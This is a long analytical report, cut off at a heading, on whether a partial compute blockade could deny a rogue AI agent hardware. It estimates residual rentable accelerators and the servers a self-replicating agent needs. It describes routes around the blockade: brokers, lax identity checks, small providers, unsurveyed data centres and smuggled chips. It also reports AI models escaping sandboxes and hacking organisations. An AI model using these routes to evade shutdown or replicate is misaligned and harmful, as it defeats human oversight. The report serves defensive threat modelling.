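# How much compute a partial blockade leaves, and how much a rogue AI agent needs

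## What a compute blockade is and what is disputed about it

A compute blockade is a coordinated refusal by the companies that rent out AI chips to serve a rogue AI agent or anyone acting for it. A rogue agent is an AI system that runs and acts outside the control of any person or organisation. The agent can send copies of itself over the internet, but each copy needs a machine to run on, and machines that can run a capable model are expensive and mostly in data centres that other people own. If the owners refuse to rent to the agent, it may have nowhere to run.

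The blockade is unlikely to be complete. Some providers would not join, and some that did would fail to recognise the agent as a customer. How much this matters depends on how much hardware the agent needs, which depends on whether it only keeps running, copies itself, or trains a better successor.

The question became less remote in 2026, when several of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from supposedly sealed-off environments and hacked into three organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A blockade is meant to stop an agent from paying for hardware month after month, which is a different task from breaking out.

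### Weights, inference and training

A language model consists mostly of its weights, also called parameters, a very long list of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. Anyone with a copy of the file containing them has the model. The developers of an open-weight model publish this file for anyone to download and run, so guarding the weights can't keep such a model from an agent, but hardware is scarcer.

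Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every weight in use. An ordinary processor can do this arithmetic, but it is very slow for a large model. An accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, is a chip built for AI computation. It does thousands of multiplications at once and keeps the weights in very fast memory close to the circuits that use them. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, but a model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs a terabyte, so operators spread large models over several accelerators. They usually do this in units of a server, a machine with eight accelerators and fast links between them. To total the computing power of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s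 with the same peak 8-bit computing speed.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. For each token of training text, the computer runs the model forwards, then works backwards through it to find how every weight should change. This takes about six operations per weight, compared with two for inference, and is repeated for trillions of tokens. If, for example, a training run used 20 trillion tokens, the same amount of computation would let the finished model write about 60 trillion. Large training runs also need accelerators that constantly exchange results over fast connections, whereas copies of a finished model can run in different countries without communicating. An agent can therefore keep running on hardware that is too limited in quantity and quality to train its successor.

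### Renting accelerators

Most people who use large accelerators rent them, either from giant cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or from neoclouds, which are smaller companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. Customers can pay by the hour or reserve machines for years. Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, an account of the 2024 fall in rental prices, describes providers that remembered earlier price collapses and so had pushed customers into commitments of three to five years at more than $4 an hour per chip. Accelerators under such contracts are part of the rental market, but a newcomer cannot rent them until the contracts end.

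The company that takes a customer's payment may not own the chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* describes brokers who arrange rentals for a cut of the price, platforms that help owners market their machines, and aggregators that run Amazon-like marketplaces for computing time. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Hydra Host* that when they tried one of these marketplaces, much of the information needed to identify the accelerators' owner was missing. Intermediaries complicate a blockade because an owner who has agreed to refuse certain customers may never learn who the customer is, and must then rely on the intermediary to enforce the refusal.

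Even a provider that ignored a blockade entirely might have nothing to rent, because GPUs have become scarce. In an earlier survey, SemiAnalysis described a buyers' market, with around a hundred GPU clouds competing for mostly the same customers. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices rose 40% in 2026, with a rush for accelerators at both the giant clouds and the neoclouds.

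### Coverage and residual capacity

The coverage of a blockade, written *c*, is the share of rentable accelerators whose providers take part. Because coverage is measured in accelerators, one giant provider can raise it more than dozens of small ones. Residual capacity is what the blockade leaves available, namely the accelerators of providers that stay out, plus those the agent could still rent from participants because their checks fail.

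Even a blockade with high coverage can leave many accelerators available. If there were a million rentable accelerators and checks never failed, 95% coverage would leave 50,000 and 99% would leave 10,000, or 1,250 servers. Both assumptions are illustrative. The count excludes accelerators that the agent or an accomplice owns, and any that the agent gains by breaking into other people's machines, because a blockade restricts only rental.

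A compute blockade in this sense is still hypothetical. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes shutdown measures that AI companies use within their own systems. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the written reasoning of the company's agents and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Anthropic has focused on testing whether its AI monitors can spot sabotage. Such measures may well stop an agent on the company's machines, but they can't stop a copy running on a server rented from someone else.

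Stopping that copy takes cooperation among companies that have little in common except their customers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a general form of this problem in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. When agents operate over public infrastructure with no central governing authority, no single organisation can apply the useful controls, which depend on shared frameworks and collective action. The report covers agents that organisations deploy on purpose, not blockades, but the same difficulty applies to a rogue agent, which has no responsible owner to whom a provider could complain.

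Providers also have to know whom to refuse. They have their own reasons to close an account over unpaid bills or hacking, but not when the customer pays on time and harms nobody. One participant in the forum discussion *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?* pointed out that a rogue agent might earn money legitimately, from freelance work or by selling software as a service, and expected such cases to be much harder to detect.

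### The 2024 exchange

Some argue that a blockade would fail because an agent that needs only a handful of accelerators will find them even under very high coverage. Others argue that the danger is a population of agents that grows or improves itself, not an agent that merely survives, and that a blockade would be effective against such a population because it needs far more accelerators. A thread on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, contains both positions and most of the arguments that people still use.

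The discussion began on 31 May 2024 with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon, written at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris. Segerie and Gédéon (2024) describe an agent that opens an account with a cloud provider, pays for a machine, installs its weights there and repeats the process. Whether this works depends largely on income. If an accelerator costs $1 an hour (their example), an agent that can steadily earn more than that can pay for another copy, and the number of copies grows roughly exponentially. They expect the number to level off, but this does not reassure them much, because a population that has stopped growing can persist like an endemic virus and spread again if it survives in even one place. If agents also learn to hide and resist shutdown, Segerie and Gédéon put the chance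 of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of human control at 60%.

In *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly on OpenAI's governance team, did not find replicating agents a compelling threat, at least while they are no more than slightly superhuman. He argued that rogue agents would operate at the fringes of society, fight off constant attempts to find them, and fall behind the laboratories, which have far more compute. He also argued that spending large sums would expose them to law enforcement.

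Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of this but thought that rogue agents would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no human organisation has had. Ngo replied that the more labour they have, the easier they are to detect and shut down. If the agents got their money through crime and spent it on compute legitimately, Ngo thought the crimes would be hard to stop, but "the 'paying for compute' part is relatively easy to stop."

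Two people disputed this. Greenblatt replied that stopping the payments would mean preventing people from buying or renting ordinary servers with eight H100s, which looked potentially quite difficult. Greenblatt guessed that a large future model would need perhaps eight to twelve of them. Hjalmar Wijk works on threat modelling at METR, an organisation that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI systems. In *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, Wijk thought that shutting down every rogue operation "might be quite tough", though limiting their scale was certainly possible. Wijk wrote that large numbers of untracked accelerators were scattered around the world, that many places would rent or sell them with very little identity checking, and that action by the United States and its allies would not be enough if a few other countries kept laxer rules.

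In the comment, Wijk argued that roughly human-level rogue agents, in a world much like that of 2024, might be hard to eliminate even if the world made a concerted effort. Insurgent groups and hacker networks have often survived such efforts. Wijk expressly did not claim that rogue agents could get 5% or more of all GPUs, or enough to rival a well-resourced legitimate buyer. Wijk thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply, and that their position would worsen as manufacturers and sellers handled newer chips with more care.

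The two sides were closer than the tone of the thread suggests. Ngo's case is strongest against a large buyer, whose spending attracts attention. Wijk and Greenblatt were thinking of a small one, and a buyer of ten or twenty servers (Wijk's calculation spread a model over twenty) looks like any start-up. So it could be easy to stop the large buyer but not the small one. Both sides had little evidence. One participant mentioned having rented three servers of eight H100s each the week before without any identity check, but a single rental of 24 accelerators in 2024 doesn't show how common such deals were then or are now.

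In the same thread, Segerie replied to Ngo that rogue agents might go on developing if the laboratories paused their work. Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI development could also easily throttle rogue agents. Greenblatt thought this was about 60% likely to be right, which was too low to feel "totally fine" about, and suspected that cutting the agents off completely might be considerably harder than slowing the laboratories down. If Greenblatt is right, surviving agents that pose little threat while the laboratories are racing could matter a good deal once the laboratories pause. Donald Hobson argued that rogue agents might even end up with more compute than the laboratories by stealing it, which refusing to rent to them would not prevent.

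Neither Ngo nor Wijk appears to have changed position since the exchange. During it, Ngo stood by the overall point but conceded that running such an operation probably takes a decent software engineer. An earlier comment had said that most humans could manage the tasks involved. Wijk withdrew a broader claim, that an agent unable to evade shutdown could pose no threat, after Greenblatt objected that it might still do harm from inside a laboratory. Ngo's later comments on the forum do not return to the subject. Wijk has since moved to the problem Greenblatt raised. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* names Wijk and Ajeya Cotra as leaders of METR's 2026 research on whether AI models could start rogue deployments inside the companies that built them. Such an agent runs on its maker's hardware, so it does not need to rent any.

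Nobody in the thread did the arithmetic for the market as a whole, which requires comparing three quantities. The first is the residual capacity, the compute that the blockade leaves, which depends on coverage and on how often checks fail. The second is the usable residual, the part of that capacity that is vacant, affordable and suitable for the agent's model. In a market as tight as that of 2026, it may be a small part. The third is the compute the agent needs, which ranges from a few servers for a single agent to whatever it takes to train a stronger one. A blockade defeats a given aim once the agent can obtain less compute than that aim requires, even if thousands of accelerators remain outside the blockade.

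## How many accelerators a partial blockade leaves

If no checks fail, a blockade with coverage *c* in a market of *N* rentable accelerators leaves a residual capacity *R* of

*R* = *N*(1 − *c*)

This is only a starting point, because some checks will fail and most of the accelerators left will already have other customers.

Coverage is a percentage, but an agent needs a number of machines, so the result is easy to misjudge. Take an agent that needs ten servers, or 80 accelerators (an assumed figure). In a market of 300,000 accelerators, a blockade has to cover about 99.97% to leave the agent short. In a market of a million, it has to cover more than 99.99%, because each uncovered percentage point contains more machines. Market size stops mattering only if the agent's need grows in proportion to it. An agent that needed a tenth of all rentable accelerators would fail at any coverage above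 90%, whatever the value of *N*.

Coverage figures close to 100% also look similar even when they leave very different numbers of accelerators. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% cuts the number left by nine tenths. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% cuts the number by nine tenths again, though coverage rises by less than one percentage point.

Nobody has measured *N* directly. There are estimates of the world's total stock of AI chips, which must be larger than *N*, and of who owns them.

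### The world's stock of AI chips

*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, put global AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Chip makers don't consistently publish how many units they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of chips from revenue, typical prices and occasional disclosures, then converts each type to H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7, for example, can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. In most of the database's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The database covers dedicated AI chips from five designers (Nvidia,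 Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). It does not subtract chips that their owners have retired, but these probably make little difference because most of the stock is recent.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. This total includes chips that were still waiting to be installed. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

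All these totals are now too low. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Counting in H100-equivalents may also understate what newer chips can do for an agent, because the unit measures arithmetic but not memory or the links between chips. On a measure that includes both, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

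### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owns the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together own just over 5%.

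Epoch AI infers the 71% from company accounts. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. Epoch divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's spending on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Using the same share for 2025 would have implied that Meta was devoting less of its capital spending to Nvidia during an AI building boom, so Epoch raised it to about 13%. Epoch also allows for discounts to very large buyers, and assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips entirely to those companies. An error of three percentage points in the final share would change the five companies' total by 600,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than most neoclouds own.

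Outside the five, the largest identified owner is CoreWeave, a neocloud with about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000, and Tesla reported 120,000. There is no breakdown by owner for most of the remainder. Epoch's researchers think that neoclouds, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of it.

### From owned to rentable

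A company that owns accelerators may keep them for its own use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes three main uses among the largest owners: renting chips to customers, supplying their own AI laboratories, and running their own products, such as the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. It is unclear which use takes the most chips. Oracle mainly rents its chips out, while Meta has no cloud division. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and some of that half runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers.

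Many of the chips that owners do rent out are committed to one tenant for years. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic has since agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal turned a private fleet into a rented one without making any chips available to anyone else. Long-term tenants have also filled the neoclouds. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) reports that the providers it rated highest had booked nearly $400 billion of future business in the roughly seven months since the previous review.

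Subtracting the chips known to be committed gives a rough upper limit on *N*. Of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, Meta owned about 1.8 million, assuming it took three months to install its chips. Google kept about 2 million for its own use, and xAI and Tesla together had nearly 700,000. That leaves about 11.5 million, or 8.6 million without the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. The true figure must be well below 8.6 million, which still includes the chips that Microsoft and Amazon use themselves, those that governments and ordinary companies bought for their own work, and those rented on long contracts by anyone other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody has published figures for these, so the number of accelerators on the open market could be several million or a few hundred thousand.

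The standard case is the one million accelerators assumed earlier. It covers the rental market without the largest multi-year contracts, which is the part a new customer might one day be able to rent. The total that providers rent out must be larger, since CoreWeave alone had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025. If the open market is really three times as large as the standard case, every residual calculated from that case should be tripled.

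### What 99% coverage leaves

The table applies the formula to the standard case, to a smaller market, and to all the chips outside the five largest owners.

| Accelerators (*N*) | Left at 90% | Left at 95% | Left at 99% | Left at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 (assumed) | 30,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 (assumed, standard case) | 100,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 4,350,000 (all outside the five largest owners) | 435,000 | 217,500 | 43,500 | 4,350 |

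A market of 300,000 accelerators would be very small, about the size of the data centre that Anthropic rents from xAI. A blockade with 99% coverage would still leave 3,000 accelerators, or 375 servers. In the standard case, it would leave 1,250 servers.

The 4.35 million is 29% of the 15 million in Epoch's January release. In this case all five of the largest owners have already joined, and the 99% applies to everyone else. The remaining 43,500 H100-equivalents are only 0.3% of the world's stock, but they would fill more than 5,400 servers of H100s. Fewer servers would provide the same computing power if they used newer chips.

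This last case overstates the compute left to the agent by treating every chip outside the five as rentable, including Tesla's. But it also understates that compute by combining the share at the end of 2025 with a total that was already too low by then. With the later total of 20 million H100-equivalents, 5.8 million are outside the five, and 99% coverage of those leaves 58,000.

### The five largest owners

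The obvious way to start a blockade is to enlist the five companies. That takes only five agreements, all with firms under American law, and covers 71% of the accelerator stock. The other 29% stays outside. If the five have the same share of the rental market, the standard case leaves 290,000 accelerators, or 36,250 servers.

Their share of the rental market may be smaller than that. The five own about 14.2 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, or about 9.4 million excluding Meta's 2.3 million and the half of Google's stock that Google keeps for itself. The other owners have 5.8 million, or 5.1 million excluding xAI and Tesla. The five therefore hold about 65% of what might be for rent, and enlisting them would leave 35% outside. This estimate is crude because it ignores what Microsoft and Amazon use internally and what the smaller owners keep for themselves. Microsoft's participation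 would also bring in some chips that it rents from neoclouds and lets its own customers use.

A government could instead impose the blockade by territory. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An American law that bound every data centre on American soil would cover about as much of the stock as agreements with the five companies, and would include American neoclouds. It would leave out 28% of the stock, including data centres that the five run abroad. Combining the two approaches would cover more than either alone, but there is no published estimate of how much they overlap.

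### The long tail of providers

After the five, CoreWeave is the best prospect, with about 4% of the world's stock, but the gains then fall off quickly. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If the estimate is right and uses a similar measure of size, those 15 average fewer than 57,000 H100-equivalents each.

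Most providers are much smaller. In its 2024 survey, SemiAnalysis found that most of the newer neoclouds had fewer than 10,000 GPUs or had not yet installed any. Most of the clusters that neoclouds were building had 2,048 GPUs or fewer. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) gives the sizes of some clusters in mid-2026. Voltage Park, an American neocloud, had one of the larger ones, with 24,000 GPUs. Deutsche Telekom had one with 10,000 in Munich, South Korea's Naver Cloud had one with 4,000, and India's E2E Networks had one with 1,024.

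One percentage point of coverage in the standard case is 10,000 accelerators. If all these clusters were on the open market, Voltage Park's would add 2.4 points and Deutsche Telekom's would add one. Adding another point would take about ten companies with clusters like E2E's. If organisers approach the largest providers first, each further point will take more agreements than the last, because only smaller providers remain. A small provider may also need as much persuading and checking as a large one.

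The fullest count of providers comes from Nanos and colleagues, who were tracking 209 in November 2025. They reviewed 84 of these and estimated that those 84 made up 95% of the market by volume. The other 125 would then share the remaining 5%, which in the standard case is 50,000 accelerators, or an average of 400 (50 servers) each.

Reaching 95% coverage takes at most 84 agreements. If the other 125 providers were all the same size, reaching 99% would take another 100. Their sizes vary, so organisers could probably reach 99% with fewer, but the last 1% would then be spread over more than 25 very small companies. Among the 125, an average provider adds only 0.04 percentage points of coverage, but its 50 servers are five times what the agent in the earlier example needed.

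The list of providers also keeps changing. SemiAnalysis was tracking 124 in October 2024 and 169 in March 2025. Some of the additions may be older companies that it had previously missed. Either way, a blockade that signed up every known provider would start to lose coverage unless someone kept looking for new ones.

The number of owners also differs from the number of providers, because the 209 providers include marketplaces, each of which may connect customers to many unlisted owners. But some providers are irrelevant to an agent because they have sold out, have not opened yet or serve only government customers. Air Street Press similarly warns about its own count that "a cluster is not always available capacity."

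Searching for data centres would not find every accelerator. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to find AI data centres, and estimates that its database contained 46% of the world's working AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database prioritises large sites, and Epoch AI warns that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. An H100 and its share of the surrounding computer equipment draw about 1.5 kilowatts, so the 10,000 accelerators left over in the standard case would need only about 15 megawatts. They could fit in one modest data centre, or in dozens of rooms that nobody would notice from above.

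Some of the remaining owners are large but may have political reasons to refuse. If Chinese companies' share of the rental market matches their 5% of the stock, and none of them join, coverage can't exceed 95% even if every other provider joins. That would leave 50,000 accelerators in the standard case. To reach 99%, the organisers would also need at least four fifths of the Chinese capacity.

China's share is probably higher than 5%, because that figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls. The chips' owners may not rent them to foreigners, but they have an obvious reason not to disclose them to the countries running an American-led blockade.

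## How many accelerators one agent needs to run

An agent that has found a provider willing to rent to it still needs enough accelerators to hold its model, so memory usually sets the minimum number. A slow accelerator only makes the model write slowly, but if the weights don't fit in the accelerators' memory, the machine has to fetch some of them from elsewhere for every token, which can take a second or more.

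### The memory formula

The minimum number of accelerators *n* is

*n* = (*P* × *b* + *W*) / *M*, rounded up

where *P* is the number of parameters, *b* is the number of bytes each parameter takes, *W* is the working memory and *M* is the usable memory of one accelerator. The serving software, which loads the model and passes requests to it, needs some memory for itself, so *M* is less than the advertised figure. The calculations below assume that 90% is usable, which is 72 of an H100's 80 gigabytes.

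Working memory mostly holds intermediate results for the model's context, which is the text it is handling. Each layer of the model stores some numbers for every token, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text whenever it writes another token. Suppose a model has 64 layers, each storing 2,048 two-byte numbers per token (assumed figures, but typical of a mid-sized model). Every token then takes 262 kilobytes, and a context of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes 26 gigabytes. Agents fill long contexts quickly, because the files they open and the output of their commands are added to the context.

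Most developers train models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that precision, a model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 gigabytes. Adding 26 gigabytes of working memory brings the total to 80, slightly more than one H100 can offer, so the formula gives two. At one byte per parameter, the total falls to 53 gigabytes and one H100 is enough. A shorter context would also let the model fit on one. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a model of this size, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, on a single 80-gigabyte A100, a chip one generation older than the H100. They also ran a 122-billion-parameter model on two H100s, which is possible only at reduced precision because two bytes per parameter would take 244 gigabytes.

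### Lower precision and mixtures of experts

Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory it takes, and rounding to 4 bits halves that again. The model becomes a little less accurate, and more so with coarser rounding. Developers can limit the drop in accuracy by rounding the weights during training, so that the model is trained to work with the rounded values.

Rounding can change how many servers an agent has to find. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits, the weights of a model that size take 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s. The formula gives ten H100s even with no working memory, so someone who rents by the server needs two servers. A single server of eight H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each, holds the weights and leaves more than 300 gigabytes for working memory. At 4 bits, the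 weights take 336 gigabytes, and one H100 server is enough.

Most of the largest open-weight models use a design called a mixture of experts. Their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one such model in July 2026. Its documentation, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts. For each token, the model uses 16 of those experts plus two that are always on, so it computes with only 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total.

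Using only some of its experts for each token makes the model much faster than its size suggests, but it hardly reduces the memory the model needs, because the next token may use different ones. Lambda, a cloud company, loads all of Kimi K3 across sixteen accelerators as a single unit.

An operator who is short of accelerators could keep most of the experts in the server's ordinary memory. But each token needs almost 60 gigabytes of weights, and moving them to the accelerators takes nearly a second at 64 gigabytes a second, the speed of a good internal connection. An agent could keep running this way, but at roughly a fortieth of the speed that operators get from a server with enough memory, so it wouldn't get much done.

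### The strongest open-weight model of late 2026

The leading open-weight model is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published on 4 November. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how much earlier the best closed models had reached the open-weight models' scores on a common index. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro had the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

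Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Both models have 2.8 trillion parameters, so K3's hardware needs are the best guide to K3.1 Pro's. At exactly 4 bits each, the parameters would take 1,400 gigabytes. When the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded K3, the files came to 1,561 gigabytes. They are larger because they also store scaling factors shared by groups of weights, and because Moonshot left some parts of the model at 16 bits.

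*Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of the widely used serving program SGLang, lists how many servers to use for each type of chip. The table compares those numbers with the formula's minimum for the weights alone.

| Accelerator | Memory per accelerator | Minimum for the weights | SGLang's configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 22 | 32 (four servers) |
| H200 | 141 GB | 13 | 16 (two servers) |
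| B200 | 180 GB | 10 | 16 (two servers) |
| B300 | 288 GB | 7 | 8 (one server) |

The configurations are larger than the minimum partly because accelerators come in servers of eight, the model needs working memory, and the software has to divide the model evenly. Three H100 servers could in principle hold the weights, but the guide probably recommends four because the model's 896 experts divide equally among 32 accelerators and not among 24. Some weights also have to be duplicated across accelerators. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's account of setting up the model, reports 102.75 gigabytes of weights on each accelerator, or 1,644 gigabytes in all, about 5% more than the files.

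The choice of chip also affects how much of the residual capacity an agent would use, because that capacity is counted in H100-equivalents. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so 16 H200s count as 16 H100-equivalents. Eight B300s count as about 18, and 16 B200s as about 36.

The easiest way to run Kimi K3, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), is on a single server with eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips. These chips are recent and in demand, but older ones also work. In July, Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, although the H100 was not on the official list of supported hardware at the time. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started, with its full million-token context available.

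Setting up a model on unusual hardware takes some skill. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a set of ready-made commands, lists the H200 as verified, but the user with sixteen H200s hit a memory bug in vLLM while loading the weights and had to switch to SGLang. An agent that can write software for a living could probably do the same.

Thunder Compute, another cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for K3. That advice is for companies that serve many customers at once, and a single agent needs fewer.

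The download page for K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has an "8-bit precision" label. This may only describe how the files pack the 4-bit numbers. If it means that each parameter takes a full byte, the weights take 2.8 terabytes and need eleven B300s, which requires two servers, until someone rounds the weights to fewer bits.

Models with about a trillion parameters usually fit on one server. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists eight H200s as the smallest unit for running one such model with 4-bit weights and a context of 256,000 tokens. The newer Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). By the formula, its weights need seven H100s at 4 bits or eight H200s at 8 bits, though the H200s would have almost no room left for working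 memory.

### A ten-terabyte model on twenty servers

A rogue agent might instead be a closed model that has obtained a copy of its own weights. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so any figure is a guess. In the 2024 forum thread, Greenblatt suggested 5 terabytes of weights at 4 bits per parameter, or ten trillion parameters. Eight H100 servers have 5.1 terabytes of memory, which is why Greenblatt's range started at eight servers.

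Wijk did the calculation for a model of the same size at 8 bits, or 10 terabytes, spread over twenty H100 servers. Each server would hold a twentieth of the layers, about 500 gigabytes, and pass its results on to the next. Wijk wanted to know whether an ordinary data-centre network, with a speed of 1 gigabyte a second, could keep up. The steps are:

1. The result that passes between servers for each token is a list of 32,768 numbers. At one byte each, that is about 32 kilobytes.
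2. A link of 1 gigabyte a second can carry about 30,000 such lists a second. Wijk halved this to 15,000 to allow for imperfect use of the link.
3. Wijk assumed that the model uses a quarter of its parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, each server's share is 2 × 10 trillion / (4 × 20), or 250 billion operations per token.
4. At 15,000 tokens a second, each server performs 3.75 quadrillion operations a second. This is 20 to 25% of what eight H100s can do at their peak.

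Commercial operators would accept 20 to 25%, so Wijk concluded that the slow network was borderline but would probably work. If it does, an agent could use ordinary servers in one data centre without paying for the special networks that usually connect them. Lambda uses such a network to keep delays low even for K3, which needs only two of Lambda's servers.

Wijk pointed out that the result would be much worse for a sparser model, which uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token. Models have since become sparser, and K3 uses about one parameter in 27. With that ratio instead of one in four, the servers would run at under 4% of their peak. A company would consider this very wasteful, but an agent that only wants to keep running might not mind, because the link would still carry 15,000 tokens a second.

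Distance is a bigger obstacle. Each token has to pass through all twenty servers before the model can start on the next token. If the servers were in different countries and each hop took an assumed 50 milliseconds, the hops alone would take one second per token.

The estimate also leaves out the time that accelerators spend reading weights from their own memory. Eight H100s can read about 27 terabytes a second, so each server takes 19 milliseconds to read its 500 gigabytes of weights, and a token takes about 0.37 seconds to pass through all twenty servers. Each copy of the agent would then write fewer than three tokens a second. Producing 15,000 tokens a second in total would require more than 5,000 copies running at once, sharing about 1.5 terabytes of working memory. That is less than 0.3 gigabytes each, around a hundredth of what the 100,000-token context in the earlier example took.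 With contexts of a useful length, the twenty servers would probably produce a few hundred tokens a second. They could still run the agent, but far fewer copies of it than the network calculation implies.

Newer chips have made the arrangement less awkward. Ten terabytes of weights fit on 39 B300s, or five servers, with a little memory left over.

### How many copies fit on one server

To write a token, an accelerator has to read the relevant weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. With batching, it handles several texts at once, reading the weights once and using them for the next token of every text. This lets a server produce many more tokens in total, until the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck or the working memory runs out.

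Each of those texts can belong to a different copy of an agent, with its own task and its own context. The number of copies that can run at the same time is

copies = server throughput / tokens per second per copy

If a server produced 10,000 tokens a second and each copy of the agent needed 50 a second (both figures are assumed), the server could run 200 copies. All 200 would share one set of weights and would stop together if the provider switched the server off, so they would be less resilient than 200 copies on separate machines.

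Measured throughput on agents' work is much lower than 10,000 tokens a second. The Belgian research institute imec tested several models on coding tasks in July 2026 and published the results in *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* A mid-sized model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,381 tokens a second on four H200s with 32 sessions running, or 43 per session. With 64 sessions it produced 1,717, or 27 per session. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in the test, produced only about 175 tokens a second on eight B200s, and 16 sessions were enough to reach that limit.

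Umans, a company that sells access to Kimi K3, measured the model's speed on one server of eight B300s (*Kimi K3 from day zero*). The server could accept 16 new prompts of 8,000 tokens at the same moment and still write 37.7 tokens a second for each, or about 600 in total. The software could keep at most 64 sessions open.

At 50 tokens a second per copy, these figures imply 34 copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on half a server, 12 of K3 on a full one, and three of GLM-5.2. Coding agents read far more than they write, and processing long inputs leaves an accelerator less time to produce output. imec also used standard settings, and it expects that tuning can sometimes double what a machine can handle. In particular, it suspects that a technique for speeding up a few sessions slowed GLM-5.2 when there were many.

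However, a copy may not need 50 tokens a second. GLM-5.2 produced 175 tokens a second across 16 sessions, or 11 each. That is about eight words a second, several times faster than people type. imec judged even eight sessions too many, because tasks then took three times as long as with Anthropic's Claude Code and human developers would complain. An agent with no one waiting for it could accept the delay. One server can therefore run between a dozen and several dozen copies of a strong model, fewer than the 200 in the illustration.

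### What an agent gives up on less hardware

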